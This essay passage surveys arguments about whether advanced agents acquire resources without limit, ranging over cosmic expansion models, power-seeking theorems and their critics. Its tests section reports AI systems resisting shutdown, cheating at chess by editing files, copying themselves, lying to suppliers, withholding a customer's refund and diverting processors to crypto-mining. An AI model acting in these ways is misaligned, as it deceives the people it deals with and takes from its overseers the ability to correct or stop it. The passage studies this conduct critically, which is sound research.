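Some of this is known engineering, since people already build solar panels, smelt iron and accelerate small objects with electromagnetic guns. NASA had a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon in 1980, but nobody has built one. The 30-gram replicator, the launch at half the speed of light and a machine that still works after a billion years in flight are conjecture. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 0.06 per cent of the speed of light.

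Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering. They ask what known physics allows, and assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Most of the plan depends on the second assumption, because people could not take a planet apart without automation. They also expect that if one method is blocked, engineers will find another, which is plausible for the solar collectors but less so for the flight.

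They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable, and a small calculation supports this view. If the fission rocket got 10 per cent less push from its fuel, the probe would have to be nearly five times as heavy. If space contained ten times as much dangerous dust, the number of probes needed for one to reach the furthest galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed would rise from about 31 to roughly 700 trillion.

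If the plan works, it removes one of Bostrom's reasons why an agent might not expand, which is that the effort would outweigh the gain. A civilisation that already used a whole star's energy could launch the probes with the energy it might otherwise use for an afternoon's entertainment. For most of the paper, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humanity had "a collective burning desire" to do this. They then considered who would do it, and thought a few enthusiasts would be enough, such as a religious movement or dissidents who wanted to get away. A government might even fill other galaxies with "police probes" to stop the dissidents, and so control those galaxies without wanting anything from them.

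### Hanson's colonists, selected for speed

The American economist Robin Hanson had already argued that the colonists' original motives might hardly matter. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards stars that nobody has settled. The average number of new places its seeds can reach alive is

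G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony with 1,000 units to spend, seeds that cost 10 units each and a survival rate of one in 100 gets a G of exactly 1.

Hanson showed that G must be 1 at the front of the wave. If it were 2, a colony there could leave earlier, with half as much to spend, and still replace itself. Its descendants would gain a little on everyone else at each stop, until they became the front. This would repeat until no colony could give up anything more for speed. Colonists at the front therefore spend whatever they have on getting further, whether or not their ancestors left home for that purpose.

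This needs only a few colonists who care about speed. If a million ships leave the solar system and ten of them carry people who would give up everything else to travel faster, then after enough stops the descendants of those ten will be the ones at the front of the expansion. The descendants of the others may be living contentedly on the worlds where their ancestors landed. An observer who met the colonists at the front would get a very misleading idea of what most people had wanted.

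Hanson compared the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. They take whatever allows fast growth, such as an asteroid with convenient metals, and ignore projects whose benefits come slowly, such as enclosing a star. He thought this might explain why we see so much unused starlight. A wave of colonists could have passed long ago and missed us, in which case astronomers should find a "wall" of them far away and rather few rich asteroids nearby.

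Hanson clearly stated the conditions his result depends on, some of which are political. Colonists' values must vary or change, colonies must be free to act on them, and nobody may enforce property rights in unsettled stars, so that whoever lands first keeps the star. Unsettled stars are then like a common pasture without the rule that Törbel's villagers made. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era".

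Armstrong and Sandberg instead disputed Hanson's assumption that colonists make many short hops, which give selection many generations to act on. If civilisations fire probes directly at distant galaxies, at most two steps separate the founders from their furthest colony, so the founders' values have little opportunity to change. *Space races*, a later paper, builds on the same plan and adds that rivalry within a civilisation might still lead it to behave differently.

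That seems right, because even a single jump can be a race. If two groups send probes to a galaxy a billion light years away, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, probes at 99 per cent of light speed arrive about 240 million years before probes at 80 per cent. Both groups can see the advantage of the faster probe without generations of selection. But a group with no rivals could use the slower probe and save the extra resources the faster one would need.

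### The 2021 model of expanding civilisations

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to the whole universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They called a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only when it meets another grabby civilisation.

They began with the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared early. Life has to get through several very unlikely "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them within a time T rises as T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long, so most civilisations should appear on old planets in the distant future. On this model, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should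 arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations set a deadline for new ones to appear, because no empty space will be left once the universe is full. A civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared early.

The model has three parameters. The first is how often grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating the present date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin. The second is the power n, which they estimate from the timing of events in the Earth's history at about 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the fact that we see no aliens.

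Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away begins to expand at half the speed of light. Its light reaches us after a billion years and its colonists after two billion, so we could watch it grow for a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, we would have only about 110 million years to notice it. If expanding civilisations exist and we see none, they are probably fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

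With these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

The estimates depend on the assumption that explains why we are early. Hanson and colleagues find that removing much of this puzzle would take both very few hard steps and a limit on how long planets stay habitable. Assuming only that habitable planets are rarer around small, long-lived stars is not enough. The emptiness of the sky cannot confirm the model, because it is one of the inputs. Hanson and colleagues call the model oversimplified and admit that we may have failed to recognise what aliens have done to their part of the universe.

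The model's justification is that species and cultures on Earth have often spread into empty territory, and that individual motives mostly do not matter in this kind of selection. It does not assume that intelligent beings generally want to expand. Even if 9,999 civilisations in every 10,000 stayed on their home planets, the remaining one could take a million galaxies. A universe full of expanders would therefore be poor evidence for the structural claim, since almost everyone with a goal might have pursued it without expanding.

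### Whether growth can continue

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, questioned whether a civilisation could grow fast enough to fill the galaxy. The Fermi paradox is that intelligent life seems likely to exist elsewhere and to have had plenty of time to reach us, but we see no sign of it. Haqq-Misra and Baum argued that writers on the paradox had based their assumption of exponential growth on human history, where such growth often ends in collapse, as the two believed it had on Easter Island. They added that some human societies, including the !Kung, have not grown exponentially. Civilisations elsewhere may therefore have collapsed, or may be growing too slowly to have arrived.

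They are right that exponential growth cannot last, even in space. An economy that begins with one star's energy and grows by 1 per cent a year needs the energy of about nine trillion stars after 3,000 years. By then it could have reached only the stars within 3,000 light years, fewer than half a billion. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) welcomes this solution from the perspective of the environmental humanities, because it challenges assumptions that people have drawn from a single planet whose economy has grown unusually fast since the 1950s.

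But even a slowly growing civilisation could fill a galaxy. Suppose the number of settled stars doubles every million years, which is growth of about 0.00007 per cent a year. All 250 billion stars of the Milky Way would have settlers after 38 million years, less than 1 per cent of the galaxy's age of about ten billion years. The settlers could spread this fast by travelling at less than 1 per cent of the speed of light.

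*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) raises the related objection that the sustainability argument treats a whole interstellar civilisation as one unit. Early humans spread over the Earth by forming new tribes, and it made little difference whether each tribe used its resources sustainably. Settlements that exhaust the resources around their stars could likewise send out a few ships first. For the argument to explain why we see no other civilisations, every civilisation would have to collapse before launching even one colony ship, or choose never to launch any. Haqq-Misra and Baum's argument is therefore a good objection to endless growth in consumption, but a rather weak one to slow expansion by a few groups.

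### Deudney's political case against expansion

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney accepted that people might become able to settle the solar system but argued that they should not. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he pointed out that the most consequential use of rockets so far has been to carry nuclear weapons. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. He expected colonies on other worlds to become independent powers, and thought their inhabitants might become different species, with less and less reason to spare one another. He also feared that a state that controlled the space around the Earth could rule everyone below. He recommended using space to monitor the Earth and support arms control, and founding no colonies for the foreseeable future.

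Deudney reverses the common argument that space colonies would let humanity survive a disaster on Earth. If he is right that expansion increases the risk of extinction, then by Bostrom's own arithmetic a utilitarian should wait. Deudney also explains how control of nature, in this case of orbits and asteroids, could again become domination of people.

His forecast of hostility is based largely on how states have behaved on one crowded planet, and colonists who depend on the Earth for spare parts might avoid conflict with it. A bigger difficulty is that his advice works only if everyone follows it. Hanson's argument requires only a few expanders, so if every country but one gave up space colonies, that one country's descendants could still settle the solar system.

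### What the empty sky can tell us

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the number would be 388 million galaxies. No civilisation seems to have reached us, and astronomers have found no galaxy that one has obviously taken over.

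We can write the number of expanding civilisations we should expect to see as N × f × v, where N is the number of civilisations that arise, f is the share that expand, and v is how visible their expansion is. An empty sky is evidence that the product is small, but we cannot infer from it which factor is responsible.

The simplest explanation for the lack of visible aliens is that civilisations are very rare. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that scientists know so little about how life begins that we should not be surprised to be alone. If we are alone, the lack of visible aliens is not evidence about what goals civilisations have. Civilisations may also destroy themselves before they expand, but Armstrong and Sandberg doubted that all of them would, because a civilisation could launch probes within a few decades of inventing the dangerous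 technologies.

Kinouchi, in *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, argues that colonists may spread unevenly and leave some regions unvisited for a very long time. We would expect to find ourselves in such a region, because settlers passing through a busier one would probably have prevented us from developing independently. The argument is reasonable if ships travel between neighbouring stars, but less so if a civilisation can send a probe directly to each star.

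*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that v may be the small factor. On this view, the silence shows that civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but machines could be spreading while producing little that we would notice. The idea is not absurd, since few people have looked for alien objects in our solar system. But it is hard to refute, because quieter machines would leave less evidence.

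An agent that always wants more energy has little reason to let starlight escape, and if it captured most of a galaxy's light, the waste heat would show up in infrared telescopes. Quiet machines could therefore have spread everywhere and still count against the belief that advanced agents usually acquire resources without limit, because they would have taken territory but left most of its resources unused.

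### Who would own the resources, and whether to wait

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It leaves unclear whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the ore. A 2015 American law grants American citizens ownership of the resources they extract, and the Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020 and dozens of countries have signed, adopt a similar position. A United Nations working group is drafting principles on the subject and is due to finish in 2027.

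These rules deal with ice and metal, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse thought AI might speed up industry so much that within decades people would have to decide what to do with the rest of the solar system and the stars beyond. Whoever first built self-copying factories in space could soon command more energy than everyone on Earth. The first to settle other stars might also keep their advantage permanently if a settled star is easy to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore wanted governments to work out rules before anyone became powerful enough to ignore them.

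One possible rule is that nobody claims anything beyond the solar system until there is wide agreement on how to share it. Even the people who care most about expansion would lose very little by their own standards. Ord has estimated that cosmic expansion puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose about one part in five million. Someone with a satiable goal would lose nothing by waiting, and a utilitarian who followed Bostrom's reasoning would accept the delay in exchange for a very small improvement in the odds of a good outcome.

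A ban would be hard to enforce. Hanson noted that nobody can easily enforce property rights against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so a ban would have to stop them from leaving. That may be possible early on, because launching a single 35-tonne fission probe takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Hiding a launch gets easier as private groups acquire their own solar collectors, so an agreement would need to come before then.

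An authority that could prevent every launch, and so keep anyone from taking other stars, would have to inspect every large power station in the solar system and be able to shut any of them down. It could then also cut off power to a city that had no plans to launch anything. The authority would dominate the people under it unless they could dismiss its officials, as the users of Ostrom's successful commons could dismiss their guards.

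## Mathematical results on power and resources, the objections, and tests on AI systems, 2016–2026

Whether an agent would want other galaxies depends on its goals, and Omohundro and Bostrom had argued only in words that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources. From 2016, other researchers tried to prove this mathematically, without assumptions about landlords, markets or upbringing, as support for the structural claim must do. The agents in these proofs choose perfectly, and the best-known proof gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal. Real AI systems make mistakes, and people choose what to train them for, so researchers have also had to test how these systems behave.

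### A universe divided into regions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California announced the first of these proofs in *New paper* (2015). Benson-Tilsen, a doctoral student, and Soares, MIRI's director, wrote the proof. In their model, a resource is anything that lets an agent take an action it could not take otherwise. Energy and steel are resources, and so is technology, since a machine that turns ore into steel makes new actions possible.

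The model's universe has a fixed number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, which may consume or produce resources. The agent gives each region's final state a score and chooses the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

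In a simplified version of their example, an agent scores one point for each 1 in region A, which starts as 0000. Region H, where people live, starts as 1010 and doesn't affect the score. The agent can burn any digit, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn two digits of A to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four digits of H, it can change all four in A, and it scores 4. It therefore burns H, even though harming the people there is not part of its goal.

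According to their first theorem, an agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, as long as the lunch needs only resources that the agent was not using elsewhere. The second, stronger theorem is that every best plan takes something from that region if the extra resources allow a better result than the agent could reach without them. The third covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Suppose the agent in the example gives an untouched H one point. Leaving H alone then scores 3 and burning it scores 4, so the agent still burns it. If an untouched H is worth three points, leaving it alone scores 5, so the agent leaves it alone.

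These results need strong assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. Its goal is a sum of separate scores, one for each region, and the regions affect one another only through the resources it moves between them. Holding more resources never hurts the agent, for example by alarming others. The agent is also outside its universe, so no one can damage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that real physics has no such boundaries between regions and that no real machine could maximise perfectly.

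Under these assumptions, the model contradicts the physicist Frank Tipler's view that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. An agent can mine both the asteroids and the Earth, so the Earth is safe only if stripping it would take more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly a hundred million joules in living matter. However, they don't estimate the resources needed, many of which would go to overcoming human resistance. Their agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would, which matches Shulman's condition for an attack.

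Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds all this plausible but unsurprising, since agents can be expected to use up things they care little about. His example is coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds up every morning. He also points out that designers can decide how much weight the agent gives to the human region. If that weight is large, the same theorems imply that the agent will bring resources in from elsewhere.

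A large weight on H would not be enough. If the agent wants 1s in H as well, it will still turn 1010 into 1111, and people who liked 1010 will lose it. The designers would also have to describe correctly what people want, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for an agent to satisfy them by accident. Thorstad is right that this claim about preferences is a separate one, which none of the three theorems proves.

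### Two doors

Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed what an agent does when its goal leaves people out. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked which actions suit most goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and earns a reward in each. The reward function sets the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They kept the states and the possible moves fixed and varied the reward function.

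Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a choice of two, and the agent must stay for ever in the room it enters. Only the rooms carry rewards, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are on the right, so the right door is optimal two times in three. With nine rooms on the right and still one on the left, the right door is optimal nine times in ten. The right door is more likely to be optimal because it leads to more rooms, even though the agent doesn't value choice itself.

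Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can earn from state s if it chooses perfectly. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over the reward functions under consideration, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

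Behind the left door, the agent gets the reward in the only room, which averages 1/2. Behind the right door, it gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, and with nine rooms the best reward averages 9/10. The averages for the right door happen to equal the chances that it is optimal, but they measure the agent's expected reward there.

The proof works without a lottery. Any three rewards, say 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in six ways, and the 9 is on the left in two of them and on the right in four. Whenever an assignment makes the left door better, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes the right door better. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, in which the right door gets at least as many votes as the left. The argument works when the options that follow one action include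 a copy of the options that follow another, and their theorems rest on this symmetry.

Shutdown is like the left door, since a machine that is off stays in one state, while a running machine can usually reach many. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player. Moving into a ghost leads to one final screen, but the other moves keep thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore avoids the ghost, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score. They conclude that such agents would, if able, generally stop people from deactivating them.

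A state with more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first move is optimal only one time in three. Similarly, a traveller might choose between flying to a hub that serves three cities and taking a direct train to a junction that serves two of them. The hub gives her more options, but it is a detour unless she wants the third city.

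Turner and colleagues proved results about options and shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The older, simpler model is still the more direct result on resources.

### Designers choose goals

Nobody assigns rewards to machines at random, so we can infer little about the goals machines will have from counting rearrangements of rewards. Thorstad imagines an agent that could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most of these acts are wrong, but that gives no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral motivation to choose a wrong one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that finding one that does not encourage harmful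 power-seeking may still be hard. They may be right, but their theorem does not measure how hard it is.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the model divides outcomes into states. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most rearrangements favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to keep machines harmless, or they can object that a sophisticated agent would regard one sheep-counting state as much like another. The objection seems right, but it means that nobody can count the relevant options before knowing what the agent cares about.

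A better defence starts from the goals people give machines. Companies want working software, sales and scientific results, and a machine can usually produce more of these when it is running than when it is off. This defence doesn't assume that goals are chosen at random. It relies on Omohundro's premise that most goals take resources, and it has the same exceptions for goals that a machine can finish.

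Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still found only weak biases. There were three, towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. A simple calculation, which is not Gallow's, shows how the first can arise. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and its desires give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which is seldom very high. The bias against it is small, since it is the best choice about 29 per cent of the time, against about 35 per cent for each of the certain outcomes.

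Gallow found no similar bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, and he thought the biases he did find gave Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that he mostly studied single decisions, whereas they expect dangerous behaviour to involve a sequence of them. This is a fair point, because resources are mainly useful for later steps. It leaves open whether agents with long plans and random desires would tend to gather resources, but does not show that they would.

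### From keeping options open to taking over

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has only one goal, whereas an agent with several may reject an action that would serve one goal because it would damage another.

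The theorems support the first claim well and the second only for some kinds of power. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the third. That leaves the third claim unproven but does not show it to be false. Gallow doubts that disempowering people even keeps an agent's options open, since the agent might then have fewer others to make deals with.

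Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what agents do. One difficulty is that we cannot always say which of two options gives more power. For example, a key to the harbour and a key to the railway station open different routes, and we cannot say which gives more power without knowing where the holder wants to go. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since someone who had both keys and everything else would not need to choose between them.

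Even if more power is better than less, an agent may not need an extreme amount. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for an act to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his argument, this depends on how the act compares with its alternatives, and seizing extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than gaining a moderate amount. A machine might also do better by working on its task directly.

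Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that for a machine far superior to people, taking over might be easy and bring large benefits. They add that some goals have no limit in time or space. An agent trying to maximise pleasure could always use more resources, unlike one that only wants to have fun tonight. A machine could also work directly on its goal while gathering power, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in less urgent ways. These replies are good if the machine has an open-ended goal and an overwhelming advantage, which are close to the conditions Bostrom set for an agent without rivals.

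### What training produces

An optimal agent makes the best possible choice every time, which no trained system does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a lottery. Some ticket will win, so by their definition a buyer has the power to win, but she cannot know which ticket to choose. They therefore define another measure of power, based on the best policy the agent knows about. By this measure, an agent has more power with two exits it can find than with three if it will never discover two of them.

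Turner grew more doubtful about how the theorem applies to real machines. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the result. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but now thought the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a very unrealistic picture of reward. In training, reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it, much as treats do when training a dog. The dog may end up sitting out of habit, or to please the trainer, without any plan to maximise treats.

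Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had by then replaced the assumption of perfect choice with a weaker one, that a decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it towards other outcomes. Suppose an agent enters the first room that looks good enough, and new settings could make any room look good to it. The agent is far from optimal, but more of the possible settings still send it through the right-hand door because that door leads to more rooms. This makes the result apply to more realistic machines. It still counts all settings equally, however, so the objection that designers choose the settings remains.

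A trained system might also be only a collection of habits, each triggered by a particular situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is useful for so many tasks that highly capable systems will probably learn it, and that a system able to plan can work out that money or computing power would help. Habits could also be dangerous if training had rewarded behaviour that happened to involve seizing resources. Both replies are reasonable, but they are predictions about what training will produce, which only experiments can confirm.

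*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, raised a simpler objection. A chess program searches only among chess moves, so no amount of computing power would let it plan a bank robbery. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but the post grants that a program with a wider range of actions might well find the tactics Omohundro described.

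In early 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this with language models. It gave several models access to a computer's command line and told them to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games, for instance by changing the file that recorded the position. It could act outside the game because the experimenters had given it command-line access. But it used that access to try to win the current game, and did not try to gather computing power for future ones.

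### Fourie's case for managing instrumental goals

If almost every useful task takes resources, perhaps designers should not expect to remove an AI system's interest in them. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues for this using Aristotle's distinction between natural things, such as oaks, which have ends of their own, and artefacts, such as beds, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. Fourie counts AI systems as artefacts, with ends that people impose through design, training and use.

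Fourie gives two explanations of instrumental goals. The structural one relies on what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A saw, for example, needs a hard blade to cut wood. Likewise, a machine needs certain things to pursue an end for a long time in a particular environment, whatever its designers would prefer. The other explanation is accident. Training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure may combine to produce behaviour that looks like an instrumental goal, although the end the designers imposed does not require it. Fourie calls this the contingent reading, but by "contingent" he means due to chance, which is narrower than dependent on social arrangements. He concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of advanced AI instead of trying to eliminate them as faults.

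His structural explanation is conditional, since the necessity depends on the end and the environment. It also supports only a limited need. A saw requires enough iron for its blade, but that gives the carpenter no reason to buy all the iron in the country. Because designers impose the end, they can choose one that requires few resources. Fourie is probably right that every useful machine needs some resources, but that doesn't justify accepting a machine that always tries to acquire more.

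### Tests on AI systems

An AI may gather resources in an experiment because the task requires them, so this behavior alone is not yet evidence of a general drive. A system with a general drive would take more than it needs across many different tasks, while one that seeks resources only for the task would stop when more would not help. Many of the tests so far do not distinguish between these cases.

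In 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language models into a simulation based on Sugarscape, an older simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. It could gather or share energy, reproduce, or attack other agents, and the researchers did not program it to want to survive. When energy was abundant, agents shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others for it at rates of more than 80 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. Compliance fell from 100 per cent to as little as 33 per cent when the route crossed a deadly poison zone.

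The scarcity experiment comes close to testing the conditional claim, since the researchers changed a circumstance and the attacks increased. But an agent about to starve takes what it needs to continue, so the attacks are no evidence that it would keep taking more than it needs. The treasure experiment is better evidence of a general tendency, because some agents put staying alive ahead of their assigned task. It is not conclusive, since an agent that died on the way could not deliver the treasure either.

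Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned these habits from their training text, much of which describes people trying to survive. If they are right, the behaviour has a human and partly social origin, and a model trained on a different society's writings might behave differently. That would favour the contingent claim over the structural one, even though the agents are machines.

Yufei He and colleagues also tested language models in 2025, in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks that tests for behaviour such as deception, avoiding shutdown and self-copying. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Models such as OpenAI's o1, which had learned largely from rewards for solving problems, behaved in such ways in about 43 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for models that had learned mainly from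 human ratings of their answers. This fits the idea that training for results encourages instrumental goals, but the models also differed in other ways, and the tasks test for much besides acquiring resources.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (January 2026), Jakub Hoscilowicz used InstrumentalEval to test how easily people could change such behaviour. He added a short passage to the end of each prompt for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One model with 30 billion parameters showed instrumental behaviour in about 82 per cent of cases when the passage encouraged it, and in about 3 per cent when the passage discouraged it. Omohundro expected that designers would have to work hard to counteract such drives, but here a few words nearly removed the behaviour. The result is much less reassuring about people who want a machine to behave badly than about well-meaning users.

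Turner's theorem applies more directly to shutdown, which Palisade tested in 2025. Its researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a series of simple mathematics problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 when it did. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that obeying the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. The models had apparently resisted in order to finish their work. Omohundro's reasoning predicts this resistance and explains why it disappeared once the instructions made clear what the work was.

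In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Mia Hopman and colleagues (2026) tested for a more general tendency to acquire resources, preserve oneself or protect one's goals by underhand means. They gave agents realistic jobs with opportunities to do these things. The agents rarely took them, even when the incentives were strong. Adding text that urged an agent to be more independent and goal-directed could produce high rates of scheming, but removing a single tool could cut the rate from 59 per cent to 3 per cent. These results count against a strong general tendency in the systems tested, though more capable systems might recognise opportunities that these missed.

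In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It started with 500 dollars and finished with about 8,000 on average. It lied to suppliers and withheld a refund it had promised to a customer. Its pursuit of money is not evidence of an instrumental drive, because Andon Labs had made money the goal. The lies are more informative, because nobody had asked for them and they were useful only as a means to that goal.

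Accidents are harder to interpret than planned tests because nobody controlled the circumstances. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents in the July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. Alibaba researchers reported a case that involved resources more directly. ROME, an agent they were training, diverted some of their processors to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks required this. The report does not establish that ROME had any plan for using the money.

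A cleaner experiment would measure when an agent stops acquiring resources. The experimenters could give it a job that needs ten hours of computing time, leave a thousand hours unguarded, and tell it when the job was done. An agent that took twelve hours, to leave a margin for error, would be seeking resources for the task. If it took all thousand, and did the same on jobs as different as translating a letter and sorting photographs, that would be good evidence of a general tendency to acquire resources.

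## Whether competition, not the goal, makes the drive unlimited

An agent that stops after twelve hours of computing time when it works alone might take all thousand available hours if a rival could use the rest against it. Writers in both traditions have noticed this effect. Horkheimer complained in his early essays that groups and nations used their power over nature against one another, and Hanson's colonists put all their resources into speed because faster ones would otherwise overtake them. If rivalry can turn a limited need into an unlimited one, agents with modest goals might acquire resources without limit only because nobody enforces an agreement between them. Institutions could then prevent this, as the contingent claim implies.

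### Two villages and a hundred hectares

Suppose two villages share a forest of 100 hectares, and each needs 30 for firewood. A village with no neighbour would take 30 hectares and leave 70. But timber can also pay for soldiers, so assume that whichever village holds more forest can seize everything the other has. If one holds 31 hectares and the other 30, the second could lose all its firewood, so it takes 32. The first then takes 33, and they continue until each holds 50 and none is left unclaimed. Each burns the wood from 30 hectares and keeps the other 20 only because its neighbour does too. If a court that both villages obey guarantees each its 30 hectares, neither needs more, and 40 stay unused.

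Neither village wants to grow for its own sake, so rivalry alone can make agents with small needs take everything. But this depends on strong assumptions. A village with 30 hectares has all it wants and gains nothing by attacking. The race starts only if each suspects that the other needs more than it admits, will need more later, or might attack out of fear. A little suspicion is enough if a village gives up little to take more land. If it gives up a thousandth of its firewood's value for each extra hectare, it gives up 2 per cent for the extra 20. It should then take them if they would make it safe and it thinks the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent.

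The example also assumes that attacking is as easy as defending. If an attacker needed more than twice the defender's forest to win, a village would be safe with a third of the total, since its neighbour could never hold more than twice as much. Each would take about 33 hectares, and another 33 would stay unused. If an attacker needed two and a half times as much, 30 hectares would be enough for safety and there would be no race.

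The result also depends on each village needing a limited amount of land. The table compares the total hectares the villages take if each needs 30 with the total if each always wants more.

| | One village alone | Two villages, no court | Two villages, a court protects what each holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs 30 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
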